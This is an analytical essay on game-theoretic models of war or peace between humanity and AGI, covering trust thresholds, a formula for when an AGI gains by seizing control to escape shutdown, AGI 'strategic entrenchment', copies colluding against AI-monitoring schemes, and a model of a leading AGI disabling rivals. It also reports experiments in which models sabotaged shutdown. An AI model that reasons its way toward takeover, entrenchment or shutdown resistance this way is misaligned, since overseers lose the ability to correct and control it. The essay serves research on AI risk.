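# From One AGI to Many: Whether Early Models of Conflict and Cooperation Hold as AI Systems Multiply and Surpass Humans

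## What decides between conflict and peace when there is one AGI

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broadly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks that can plan and pursue goals on its own. Several researchers have used simple game theory to ask whether humanity and a first AGI would fight or coexist. Most of their models have one AGI, one human side and a single round, so it is unclear whether the conclusions hold when there are many AI systems or when those systems surpass humans.

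The baseline game comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). Each side gets 3000 if neither attacks, 5000 if it attacks while the other stays passive, 1000 if both attack, and 0 if it stays passive under attack. Both would do better if neither attacked, but attacking yields more whatever the other side does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking is therefore each side's dominant strategy, and war is the only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone). This result depends on the temptation payoff (what a side gets by attacking while the other refrains) being larger than the payoff of peace. If it were smaller for both sides, neither would gain by attacking alone, and peace would also be an equilibrium.

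A 2025 essay extends the baseline to explore when this happens. It keeps the single round and the single AGI but changes the payoffs, the identity of the human player and, in its last variant, the options. It does not analyse which of its equilibria would last as the population of AI systems changes or as they become superintelligent (far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). The numbers are illustrative rather than measured, so their ranking matters more than their size.

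Even a side that prefers peace may attack out of fear, and the payoffs also fix how much trust it takes to prevent that. Write R for the payoff of peace, T for the temptation payoff, P for mutual attack and S for staying passive under attack. A side that thinks the other will refrain with probability q expects qR + (1 − q)S from refraining and qT + (1 − q)P from attacking. When R is larger than T, refraining is the better choice if

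q > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

Here P − S is how much a side loses by staying peaceful when the other attacks, and R − T is how much it loses by attacking when the other would have kept the peace. When T is larger than R, and fighting back is better than staying passive, a side does better by attacking, however much it trusts the other.

### Economic ties and the trust they require

Suppose first that the economy already depends moderately on the AGI. It runs parts of supply-chain logistics and helps balance the energy grid, while humans still control power plants, data centres and maintenance. Peace is now worth 3500 to each side. Humanity's temptation payoff falls to 3000, because shutting the AGI down would sharply reduce productivity. The AGI's temptation payoff falls only to 4000, because it could seize much of the infrastructure it needs.

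Humanity would now refrain from attacking if it thought the AGI was more than 50% likely to refrain too. But the AGI still does better by attacking, whatever humanity does. Humanity can work this out, so both attack. Each ends up with 500, half of what the baseline war leaves it, because the fighting now destroys systems that both were using. Moderate integration therefore makes war more damaging to both sides but no less likely.

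Under deep integration, the AGI relies on people to extract raw materials and to expand and maintain its data centres, and people have grown rich on what it produces. Peace gives each side 4000. Attacking a passive opponent gives the AGI 3000 or humanity 2000, and the victim still gets 0. If both attack, each still gets 500. Each side now gains less from attacking a passive opponent than from peace, so the game is a stag hunt, with one peaceful equilibrium and one hostile one.

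Humanity loses 500 if it refrains from attacking and the AGI attacks, and 2000 if it attacks when the AGI would have refrained. It therefore refrains if it thinks the probability that the AGI will refrain is above 500/2500, or 0.2. The AGI also loses 500 if its trust is misplaced, but only 1000 if it breaks a good peace, so it needs a probability above 500/1500, or one third.

The game has a third equilibrium, in which both sides randomise. Humanity attacks with probability 0.67 and the AGI with probability 0.8. In a mixed equilibrium, each side's probabilities are whatever makes the *other* side indifferent. Humanity attacks with probability 0.67 because the AGI then meets restraint one time in three, which is exactly its trust threshold. Likewise, the AGI attacks with probability 0.8 because humanity's threshold is 0.2. The essay misreads such probabilities when it treats this equilibrium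 as a pessimistic outcome, and when it takes attack probabilities of 77 to 78% in a similar game between a state and an AGI as a strong bias toward conflict.

A high attack probability in the mixed equilibrium is therefore a good sign, because it means that little trust is enough for peace. Doubling the value of peace to the AGI, from 4000 to 8000, lowers its trust threshold from 0.33 to 0.09 and raises humanity's attack probability in the mixed equilibrium from 0.67 to 0.91. Read as a forecast, this would imply that a more valuable peace makes humans more aggressive, which is implausible. The mixed equilibrium is also unstable: if both sides become slightly more trusting, each does best to refrain from attacking, and if they become slightly less trusting, each does best to attack.

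Risk dominance is a better guide to which equilibrium wary players would pick. It compares equilibria by multiplying what each side would lose if it alone departed from them. The product is 2000 × 1000, or 2,000,000, for peace and 500 × 500, or 250,000, for war, so peace is risk-dominant by a factor of eight.

This result depends on a questionable payoff. A humanity that trusts the AGI and is then destroyed gets 0, only 500 less than it gets from a ruinous war. Most people would rate extinction as much worse than that. If the payoff were −10,000, humanity would need to believe the AGI was peaceful with a probability of at least 0.84 before trusting it, and war would be risk-dominant. War becomes risk-dominant once the payoff falls below −3500. Peace remains an equilibrium however bad defeat is, but humanity needs more trust to choose it as defeat gets worse.

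### A lab or a state in place of humanity

A single company will probably hold the off switch of the first AGI, and its interests differ from humanity's because it worries about bankruptcy and rivals. Its payoff from attacking its own AGI is only 2000, because a competitor may then overtake it.

Early in deployment, the AGI depends on the lab for specialised hardware, maintenance, money and legitimacy. An attack would also give a rival lab the chance to build a competing AGI that might neutralise the first one. Attacking a peaceful lab therefore earns the AGI 1500, compared with 4000 if both keep the peace and 200 if both attack. The AGI refrains from attacking if it thinks the probability that the lab will also refrain is above 0.07, while the lab's threshold is 0.2. Peace requires less trust here than in any other two-option variant.

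Later, the AGI has spread its operations over several systems, learned to maintain itself, found partners elsewhere and secured its own resources. Peace with the lab is still worth 4000 to it, but its temptation payoff has risen from 1500 to 5000. Attacking is again the AGI's dominant strategy. The lab would still prefer peace, and would refrain from attacking if its trust were above 0.29, but it can predict that the AGI will attack, so both attack and get 800 each.

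The switch to conflict looks abrupt because the essay compares only two stages. Between them, the trust the AGI needs in order to choose peace rises steadily. With the other late-stage payoffs in place and a temptation payoff of 3000, the AGI must assign a probability of 0.44 to the lab being peaceful. Peace stops being risk-dominant at 3680, the required probability reaches 0.89 at 3900, and the peaceful equilibrium is about to disappear at 4000. The lab would therefore see relations become more fragile well before war became inevitable.

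This result is the essay's own indication that capability matters, since more capable systems are better at maintaining themselves and getting resources independently. But the result also depends on the value of peace staying fixed while the value of attack more than triples. If a more capable AGI gained 6000 from cooperating with the lab, the game would again be a stag hunt. The outcome depends on whether the AGI's gain from attacking grows faster than its gain from cooperating, which is a question about technology and economics that cannot be answered from the matrix.

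The essay's next human player is a great power that has built its AGI into defence, intelligence and economic planning. A victorious AGI gets a payoff of 1800, compared with 3500 for peace, because it has disabled the people who ran its power stations and cooling systems, and its hardware starts to fail within days. A state that attacks a cooperative AGI gets 1500 because it has wrecked its own logistics and fallen behind its rivals. Peace is the better choice for each side if it thinks the probability that the other will be peaceful is above about 0.23.

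The essay compares this to the Cold War shift from first-strike planning to secure second-strike forces. The parallel is loose because a second-strike force deters by threatening retaliation, whereas here the attacker would suffer from losing something it needs. The protection therefore ends if the attacker no longer needs what it would destroy.

| Game | Human side: temptation / peace | AGI: temptation / peace | Trust the human side needs | Trust the AGI needs | Pure equilibria |
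|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5000 / 3000 | 5000 / 3000 | none suffices | none suffices | war |
| Moderate integration | 3000 / 3500 | 4000 / 3500 | 0.50 | none suffices | war |
| Deep integration | 2000 / 4000 | 3000 / 4000 | 0.20 | 0.33 | war, peace |
| Lab, early | 2000 / 4000 | 1500 / 4000 | 0.20 | 0.07 | war, peace |
| Lab, later | 2000 / 4000 | 5000 / 4000 | 0.29 | none suffices | war |
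| Nation-state | 1500 / 3500 | 1800 / 3500 | 0.23 | 0.23 | war, peace |

### A third option for each side

The games so far let each side choose only between all-out attack and doing nothing. The last variant gives each side a third option. The AGI can choose "strategic entrenchment", in which it makes itself too useful to remove, builds backup computing and energy supplies, and slowly gathers influence and allies. The state can choose "managed integration", in which it grants the AGI computing power in stages under cryptographic guarantees, gives it a minority political voice (perhaps 15% of legislative seats), and designs infrastructure to keep depending on human labor. The payoffs are listed below, with the AGI's first.

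| | State attacks | State ignores | State manages integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI attacks | 500, 500 | 3000, 0 | 2500, 500 |
| AGI ignores | 0, 1500 | 4000, 4000 | 4200, 4500 |
| AGI entrenches itself | 500, 1000 | 4500, 4100 | 4800, 4800 |

Entrenchment now beats ignoring for the AGI whatever the state does, and managed integration beats ignoring for the state whatever the AGI does. The essay concludes that entrenchment with managed integration, at 4800 each, is the only pure-strategy equilibrium, but (Attack, Attack) is also one. If both attack, each gets 500. The AGI would still get 500 if it alone switched to entrenchment, as would the state if it alone switched to managed integration. These ties make the equilibrium weak, but a Nash equilibrium requires only that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

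It is fragile because if either side sees even a tiny chance that the other will not attack, its new option is strictly better than attacking. In the trust formula, the loss from misplaced trust has fallen to zero, and so has the threshold. This route to peace makes the trusting side harder to hurt, whereas the deep-integration game made coexistence more valuable.

But the ties depend on the particular payoffs chosen. If an AGI under attack got 400 when entrenched and 500 when fighting, attacking would again be its strict best reply to an attack, and it would need a little trust (about 0.04) before it held back. The game is better described as a stag hunt in which peace requires very little trust than as one that rules out conflict.

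This matrix is also in tension with the lab game, where backup computing, independent energy and outside partners raised the AGI's temptation payoff from 1500 to 5000. Here the same assets are part of a peaceful strategy, and an attacking AGI gets at most 3000. This is possible because the AGI must choose either entrenchment or attack. A real AGI could entrench itself first and attack later from a much stronger position, but the matrix omits the payoff for doing so.

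### Surrender, and the limits of a single turn

In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Totschnig (2025) argues that writers on AGI risk have mostly worried about a system that pursues its assigned objective in an unforeseen and disastrous way, and have neglected the chance that it comes to see humans as a threat to its existence and tries to eliminate them. If each side can destroy the other, war could follow. Efforts to control an AGI might then cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

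Totschnig's earlier conference abstract, *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the prisoner's dilemma among its keywords. By 2025 he had moved to an assurance game, or stag hunt. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) report that he thinks war is possible in this game even when both sides are well-disposed. His remedy, they report, is for humanity to surrender first, in a way the AGI can observe, if the probability that the AGI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

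The deep-integration payoffs (which are not Totschnig's own) show how surrender could make sense. Suppose humanity visibly gives up its ability to attack. An AGI that values peace at 4000 and conquest at 3000 then has no reason to strike, because it has nothing to fear. An AGI with the late-stage payoffs of the lab game strikes anyway, and humanity gets 0. If c is the probability of the first kind of AGI, surrender is worth 4000c to humanity. A certain war is worth 500, so surrender is better than war if c exceeds 1/8. A successful surprise attack on a passive AGI is worth 2000, so surrender is better than that only if c exceeds 1/2.

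Surrender removes fear as a reason for conflict, but not temptation. Whether to surrender therefore depends on c, which humanity would have to estimate before giving up the means to correct a mistake. The calculation also carries over the assumption that extinction is worth 0. If extinction is instead worth −10,000, surrender is better than certain war only if c is above 0.75.

Mossakowski and Grass find the proposal far too pessimistic and the model behind it too static. They argue that the model leaves attack and surrender as the only options, and that a game in which each player gets a single turn is too simple for relations between humans and AGI. They also argue that it gives too little weight to how people can show they are willing to cooperate. They propose that developers guide the system closely at first and hand over authority step by step, so that early failures happen while the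 system is still weak. They offer little practical evidence for this, mainly a correspondence with one Claude-based multi-agent system and its operator.

The criticism of single-turn models applies to every variant in the table above. More turns would not necessarily bring peace, because a side that has been permanently disabled by an attack cannot respond in the next turn.

Mossakowski and Grass also consider alternatives to the Nash equilibrium. In a Berge equilibrium, each player maximises the other's payoff. This would solve the problem, but each side must know the other's goals, believe that the other is reciprocating, and be able to detect betrayal. They concede that current AI development meets none of these conditions. A correlated equilibrium requires less. Both players observe a shared signal, such as a public constitution or an agreed scientific risk model, and neither gains by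 departing from what it recommends. Such a signal could lead both sides to peace in the deep-integration game. It could not do so in the baseline game or the late lab game, because attacking is the AGI's dominant strategy there and the AGI would gain by ignoring any recommendation to refrain.

### When the threat of shutdown continues over time

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, partly models a longer game. The AGI earns a reward r in each time step that it keeps running, and humans shut it down for good with probability p per step. It discounts the future by a factor γ, so a reward one step ahead is worth γ times as much as one now. At any point it can take over, which brings a one-time loss of C and ends the risk of shutdown.

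Compliance is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)), the value of a stream of rewards that may stop at any step. An immediate takeover is worth −C + γr / (1 − γ), since the AGI forgoes one step's reward and then collects r forever. The "confrontation incentive" is the difference:

Δ = −C + γr / (1 − γ) − r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

For a patient AGI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, takeover is worth 99r minus its cost and compliance is worth about 50.25r, so the AGI attacks if the cost is below 48.75r. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, this threshold falls to about 3.74r. A very short-sighted AGI, with γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, would not attack even if attacking had zero cost.

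Saklakov also states, based on earlier theorems about power-seeking, that a misaligned AGI (one pursuing goals that its makers or humanity do not want) will almost always have a positive incentive for conflict. But in one of his own examples, where the cost is 50r, a patient AGI (discount factor γ = 0.99) does slightly better by complying.

The formula quantifies Totschnig's worry about control. If humans cut the shutdown risk from 1% to 0.1% per step, the break-even cost for the patient AGI drops from 48.75r to about 8r. If they cut it to zero, compliance is worth 100r, while a takeover is worth only 99r even if it costs nothing. Avoiding shutdown is the AGI's only reason to take over in this model, because it earns the same r whether or not humans control it. In the baseline game, a successful attacker also seizes resources, so promising to leave the AGI running would not remove that motive.

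Greater capability pushes Δ in both directions. It makes a takeover easier, which raises the AGI's incentive to attempt one. But it may also leave humans unable to shut the AGI down, in which case the AGI has no reason to attack in the model. The result would be peace of a sort, but humans would have lost control.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. A superintelligence might come close to that certainty, but an AGI that humans could still defeat would not, so the assumption matters a great deal for an AGI of roughly human level. If a takeover succeeds with probability s and failure means shutdown, attacking in the main example is worth 99rs minus its cost. Even at zero cost, attacking is better than peace only if s is above about 0.51. At a cost of 10r, s must exceed 0.61.

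Saklakov then adds a human player who can either trust the AGI or shut it down first. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. If Δ is zero or positive, he says, no stable peace exists. This is the same condition as before, with takeover as the temptation payoff and compliance as the payoff of peace. His claim is slightly too strong when Δ is exactly zero, because an indifferent AGI gains nothing by attacking. Peace is then still a weak equilibrium, as mutual attack was in the three-strategy game. A negative Δ does not guarantee peace either, since Saklakov acknowledges that humans who wrongly suspect an aligned AGI may strike first.

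He conjectures, but does not prove, that a system with several AGIs could become unstable if even one of them has a non-negative incentive to seize power, because its attack would force humans and the other AGIs to react. Peace would then require a negative Δ for every advanced system. Two misaligned AGIs might race to confront humanity first, each hoping to gain an advantage over the other, and human factions might compete for an AGI's loyalty. He thinks even two aligned AGIs could fight over small differences in their goals.

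If the conjecture is right, adding more AGIs is enough to make peace harder. If each of 20 AGIs has an independent 5% chance of a non-negative incentive for conflict, the chance that at least one has it is 64%. But the conjecture and this calculation both assume that each AGI's incentive stays the same as others appear. A rival could change the odds of a successful takeover and how much the winner keeps.

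## How many players there are when systems are copies of each other

The 64% figure for 20 AGIs comes from treating their incentives as independent. If all 20 were copies of one model and shared its incentive, the chance that at least one had reason to attack would be 5%, the same as for a single AGI. With four models and five copies of each, the chance would be about 19%.

In game theory, a player is anything that makes its own choices and has its own payoffs. A running AI system may not qualify. One developer can run thousands of copies of a model, rival developers can train on much of the same text, and a single company can own systems that have little else in common. Counting every running system as a player will therefore often overstate the number of players. But copies of the same model can have conflicting interests, so counting each model as one player can understate it.

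### How correlation affects trust

Under deep integration, humanity refrains from attacking if it thinks the AGI is more than 20% likely to refrain. Suppose n systems replace the single AGI, each refrains with probability 0.99, and one attack is enough to end the peace. If the systems choose independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 for 10 systems and 0.37 for 100. At 161 systems it falls below 0.2, and humanity does better to attack even though each system is 99% likely to refrain. If the systems are exact copies that always act alike, the chance stays at 0.99 however many there are.

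The example keeps the payoffs of the game with one AGI, so a lone attacker among 161 systems does as much damage as the single AGI did, and humanity loses no more by attacking 161 systems than by attacking one. The example also assumes that no system reacts to what the others do.

Which case is safer depends on the assumption about damage. In both cases, 1% of the systems attack on average. If the 161 systems are independent, usually at least one attacks, but almost never many. If they are copies, there is a 99% chance that none attack and a 1% chance that all of them attack at once. If humanity could defeat a few attackers but not 161, it would be safer with independent systems.

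It also matters what the 1% stands for. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, choose their words partly at random, so two copies can respond differently to the same input. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model shared its bias on each question, but their remaining errors were almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.01 and 0.03). If the 1% is the chance that training gave a model a hidden disposition to attack, all its copies share that disposition and the 0.99 holds. If it is the chance that any one run of a peaceful model goes wrong, the copies are as risky as independent systems.

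Many cases will lie between these extremes. Suppose that with probability w a single draw determines what all the systems do, and that otherwise each draws separately. The chance that all refrain is then

0.99w + (1 − w)0.99ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not. If w is 0.21, the total never falls below 0.2, however many systems there are. In this example, a modest correlation is therefore enough to preserve humanity's trust.

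### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Copies may also have to decide whether to attack each other. Suppose two exact copies play the baseline game (3000 each for peace, 1000 each for war, 5000 for a lone attacker) and each cares only about its own payoff.

Causal decision theory recommends the act that causes the best outcome. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, and each gets more by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1000 each. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Refraining is very strong evidence that the other copy will refrain too, so each copy expects about 3000 from refraining and about 1000 from attacking, and refrains. Functional decision theory, introduced in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), recommends the output of the agent's decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome. Both copies run the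 same procedure, so its output determines what both do, and they refrain.

A causal decision theorist would object that a copy always gains 1000 or 2000 by attacking, depending on what the other does, and that refraining is evidence that the other will refrain but does not cause it to. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the two choices are logically connected, so one copy cannot attack while the other refrains. The dispute is still open, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) acknowledges.

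Imperfect copies may also cooperate. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* suggests that cooperation is prudent against an opponent that makes the same choice 90% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. With the baseline payoffs, refraining is then worth 2700 and attacking 1400, and refraining is better whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7 (about 0.71). If a copy that fails to match always attacks, that threshold falls to 1/3. An evidential reasoner therefore has to estimate how the two choices are connected. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) points out that such a reasoner cannot decide without explicit probabilities for the choices' possible common causes.

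Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend this reasoning to more players. They define b as the probability that another agent would change its strategy in the same way as the agent now deciding. When b is 0, their equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, all agents play the strategy that is best for everyone if everyone plays it. In between, with n equally similar players, a player's equilibrium payoff falls short of that best common result by at most

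R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

where R is the difference between its highest and lowest possible payoffs. If b is 0.99, the maximum shortfall is 1% of R for two players but 80% for 161. This is a worst case, and in some games the players do much better. In the paper's public-goods game, where each player is tempted to let the others contribute, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once b is above 0.5. Still, the general guarantee weakens quickly with numbers unless the copies are exact.

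Kundu and colleagues also tested nine language models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma (one played only once), telling each how similar it was to the other player. When the instructions left out similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch by 60–80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, often reasoning that its choice could not affect the other player's. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels. Cooperation fell when there was more than one other player.

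Some of these models may have responded more to the label than to any real similarity. Of the five tested further, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when a high score supposedly came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. An agent that cooperates for such a poor reason could easily be exploited by one that only claims to be similar.

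Copies of an AGI that cooperate with each other need not cooperate with humans. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) shows that a functional decision theorist defects in the prisoner's dilemma against an agent that does not share its decision procedure. Humans do not share an AGI's procedure, so its copies could cooperate with each other and still attack humanity. They could also undermine safety schemes in which AIs police each other, because those schemes rely on the AIs not colluding.

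Copies of a model sometimes do worse because they act alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) paired copies of the same model and found that they tended to coordinate well in stag hunts and public-goods games. They did badly in games where each had to choose a different action, because nothing told them which copy should do what. Copies need some way of telling themselves apart to divide up work or take turns.

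### How alike current models are

Studies of how similar models are often compare their mistakes, because accurate models agree on many questions by being right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

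Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies and architectures. If this continues, independently developed systems will become more alike as they improve, and their number will increasingly overstate their diversity. But part of the agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

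Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They adjusted for how tempting each mistake was, which they estimated from the other models' answers. Shared failures were still more common than chance would predict. They also measured how much structure two models' answers to open-ended prompts shared by checking how well the texts compressed together. The excess of shared failures was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore cut the excess by about half, but not eliminate it.

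Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent voters. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. If k voters have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

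k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For these nine models, the result is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The same measure gave 5.79 for human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

Similar results appear in more practical tasks. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models looking for such packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

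The number of effective votes measures how much extra information each model adds, not how many players there are. Models that make the same mistakes on test questions would not necessarily attack together. If attacks were as correlated as the errors in Kohli's study, and followed the shared-draw pattern above, w would be 0.391 and the chance that all systems refrain would never fall below 0.38. But a different pattern could produce the same average correlation and a different chance of peace, and decisions to attack may be much more or much less correlated than answers about sentences.

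### When copies are separate players

Systems that think alike can still want different things. In the dilemma between copies, each copy wants the higher payoff for itself. If both wanted only the highest total payoff, there would be no dilemma, and they could be treated as one player.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as separate agents. If both are content whenever either gets what she wants, one can take the blame while the other carries on. Deterring them then requires punishing both, as if they were a single agent. Arbel and colleagues conclude that AI agents should be counted by coherent sets of goals, whether a set belongs to one running copy or to a group.

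Copies with identical goals can still conflict if those goals are "indexical", meaning that they refer to the agent that has them. For example, a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Two copies are therefore rivals if each wants to be the one that helps a user or the one that controls a data centre.

Instructions can have the same effect. Suppose a shop and its customer each use a copy of the same model to negotiate a price. If each copy does its job, any gain for one is a loss for the other. Kundu and colleagues would not count them as exact copies either, because their definition requires the same instructions as well as the same base model, numerical precision and surrounding software. Tieman and Markou likewise recommend comparing complete configurations, including memory, tools and past interactions. Copies that start out identical can diverge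 as they accumulate different memories.

As long as owners control their systems, each owner counts as one player, whatever models it uses. Two rival companies that use the same model are therefore two players, and a company that uses several models is one. If the systems stop obeying, the number of players depends on the systems' own goals instead, and copies owned by rivals might have more in common with each other than with their owners.

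There is a little evidence about whether current models care what happens to their copies. In experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But being told that the shutdown was permanent could explain the result without any concern for copies.

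Behaviour alone may not show how many players there are, since two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a legal solution, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name. The AIs running it would have a strong reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because others might spend its resources on something else. Over time, each corporation should come to act as one agent. The argument depends on competition eliminating badly run corporations, and on AIs being able to tell which other AIs share their goals.

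### Reading results for "N players"

A standard result for N players assumes N sets of payoffs and N independent choices. Copies can violate either assumption without violating the other, so N may depend on the question. Suppose 1,000 systems run on five models and work for 300 competing firms. N is closer to five when the question is how likely a training flaw is to make at least one system attack. It is 300 when the question is how the firms compete, if the systems do what the firms want. If every system had its own indexical goals (goals that refer to itself) and could act on them, there would be 1,000 sets of payoffs, but systems running on the same model could still make linked choices.

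The number of players can also change even if the number of models stays the same. If a company starts another 10,000 copies that share one goal, a theorem that peace becomes harder as the number of players grows may not apply. It may apply if a rival starts using the same model for its own ends.

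## Whether striking first pays when there are several rivals

Saklakov's AGI has only humans to defeat. An AGI with rivals must also disable them, preferably before they can protect themselves, so timing matters as well as strength. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in a draft, *The Polarity Problem*. They ask how likely it is that one AI system ends up dominant (a unipolar outcome) once at least one power-seeking AGI exists.

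They think humanity would probably be safer with several surviving systems. If each AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner would probably be misaligned, but about a tenth of a large population would be aligned and could side with humanity. They accept that a long war between AIs could also kill humans as bystanders.

They wrote the draft for a fellowship and asked for comments on it. The Center for AI Safety's page on Cameron Kirk-Giannini's work there lists the paper without a journal, although it gives the journal for another paper by the same pair.

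### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

In the simplest version, the first AGI (the leader) tries to disable the second (the laggard) as soon as it can, and the laggard prepares a defence as soon as it can. The model has four parameters, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is acting on its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence.
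- Lag time (LT) is how much later the laggard's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike at TT + AT, and the laggard's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out. The leader therefore wins if

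AT < DT + LT

The laggard's defence must take less time to prepare than the leader's attack, and the difference must be at least as long as the lag.

The simple model makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader can only attack or pursue other goals, and the laggard can only defend or pursue other goals.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as possible.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AGIs.
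5. An attack succeeds if, and only if, the target has not completed a defence.
6. There is only one round.
7. Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
8. They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four later in the draft and leave the others mostly for future work.

Nobody knows how long any of this would take, so they show how to work with probabilities instead. Suppose someone expects the lag to last months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities to the six possible orderings:

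| Ordering | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | 0.70 | yes |
| LT > DT > AT | 0.20 | yes |
| DT > AT > LT | 0.01 | yes |
| DT > LT > AT | 0.01 | yes |
| AT > LT > DT | 0.04 | only if AT < DT + LT |
| AT > DT > LT | 0.04 | only if AT < DT + LT |

The four certain wins add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome. Almost all of this, 0.91, comes from the orderings in which the lag is longer than the attack, so someone who expected rivals to appear within days of each other would get a very different answer.

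A second example in the draft shows the same thing. The leader is almost certain to win with an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, but its chance is only about 0.003 with averages of 15, 30 and 3. The figure of 0.92 illustrates how to use the model and is not a forecast.

### What happens when systems get faster

The draft proposes limiting the resources that AGIs can use as one way to protect laggards. Suppose an attack takes 100, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader wins narrowly, because its attack finishes at 100 and the laggard's defence would not be ready until 50 + 51, or 101. If scarcer resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack finishes at 150 and the defence is ready at 75 + 51, or 126, so the laggard survives.

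Greater capability has the reverse effect. If attack and defence both become k times faster while the lag stays the same, the leader wins if AT/k < DT/k + LT, which means

k > (AT − DT) / LT

With the figures 150, 75 and 51, the threshold is 75/51, or about 1.47. Making both systems 50% faster is therefore enough for the leader to defeat a laggard that was previously safe. At ten times the speed, the leader wins if the lag is above 7.5, and at 100 times the speed, if it is above 0.75. If defence already takes longer than attack, the leader wins at any speed.

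Defence might improve faster than attack, but this would be of limited help to a laggard. Even if the laggard could defend itself instantly after its takeoff, the leader would win by striking before that takeoff was over. In the example, the leader can do this once attacks become 2.94 times faster (150/51). The laggard would then need protection that its developers had built in beforehand. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend something similar, in which human engineers find and patch a system's weaknesses early to give it a head start.

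Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, however, expect the lag between the first and second systems to shrink as more AGI projects fill the gaps between levels of capability. Suppose that projects begin takeoff at random moments in a window of 153 time units. The average gap between the first two is then 153/(n + 1) for n projects, which is 51 for two projects and 15.3 for nine. With a gap of 15.3, systems must become 4.9 times faster before the leader wins. More projects can therefore offset greater speed, but offsetting a 100-fold increase in speed takes roughly 100 times as many projects.

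The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the shape of a takeoff matters too. The draft quotes his example, in which one project leads another by six months. Each needs nine months to reach a "crossover" point, after which its AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader is then strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover. The Lag-Attack-Defense model does not account for this, because in it an attack on an undefended target succeeds however strong the two sides are. If strength could overcome a completed defence, a leader that can turn a short lead into overwhelming strength would do better than the inequality suggests.

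### Letting each system choose, and adding more of them

An AGI that is able to attack may still decide not to. In the next version of the model, the leader compares the expected value of attacking with the value of leaving its rival alone. If victory is worth W, a failed attack F and not attacking N, it attacks if its chance of winning is above

(N − F) / (W − F)

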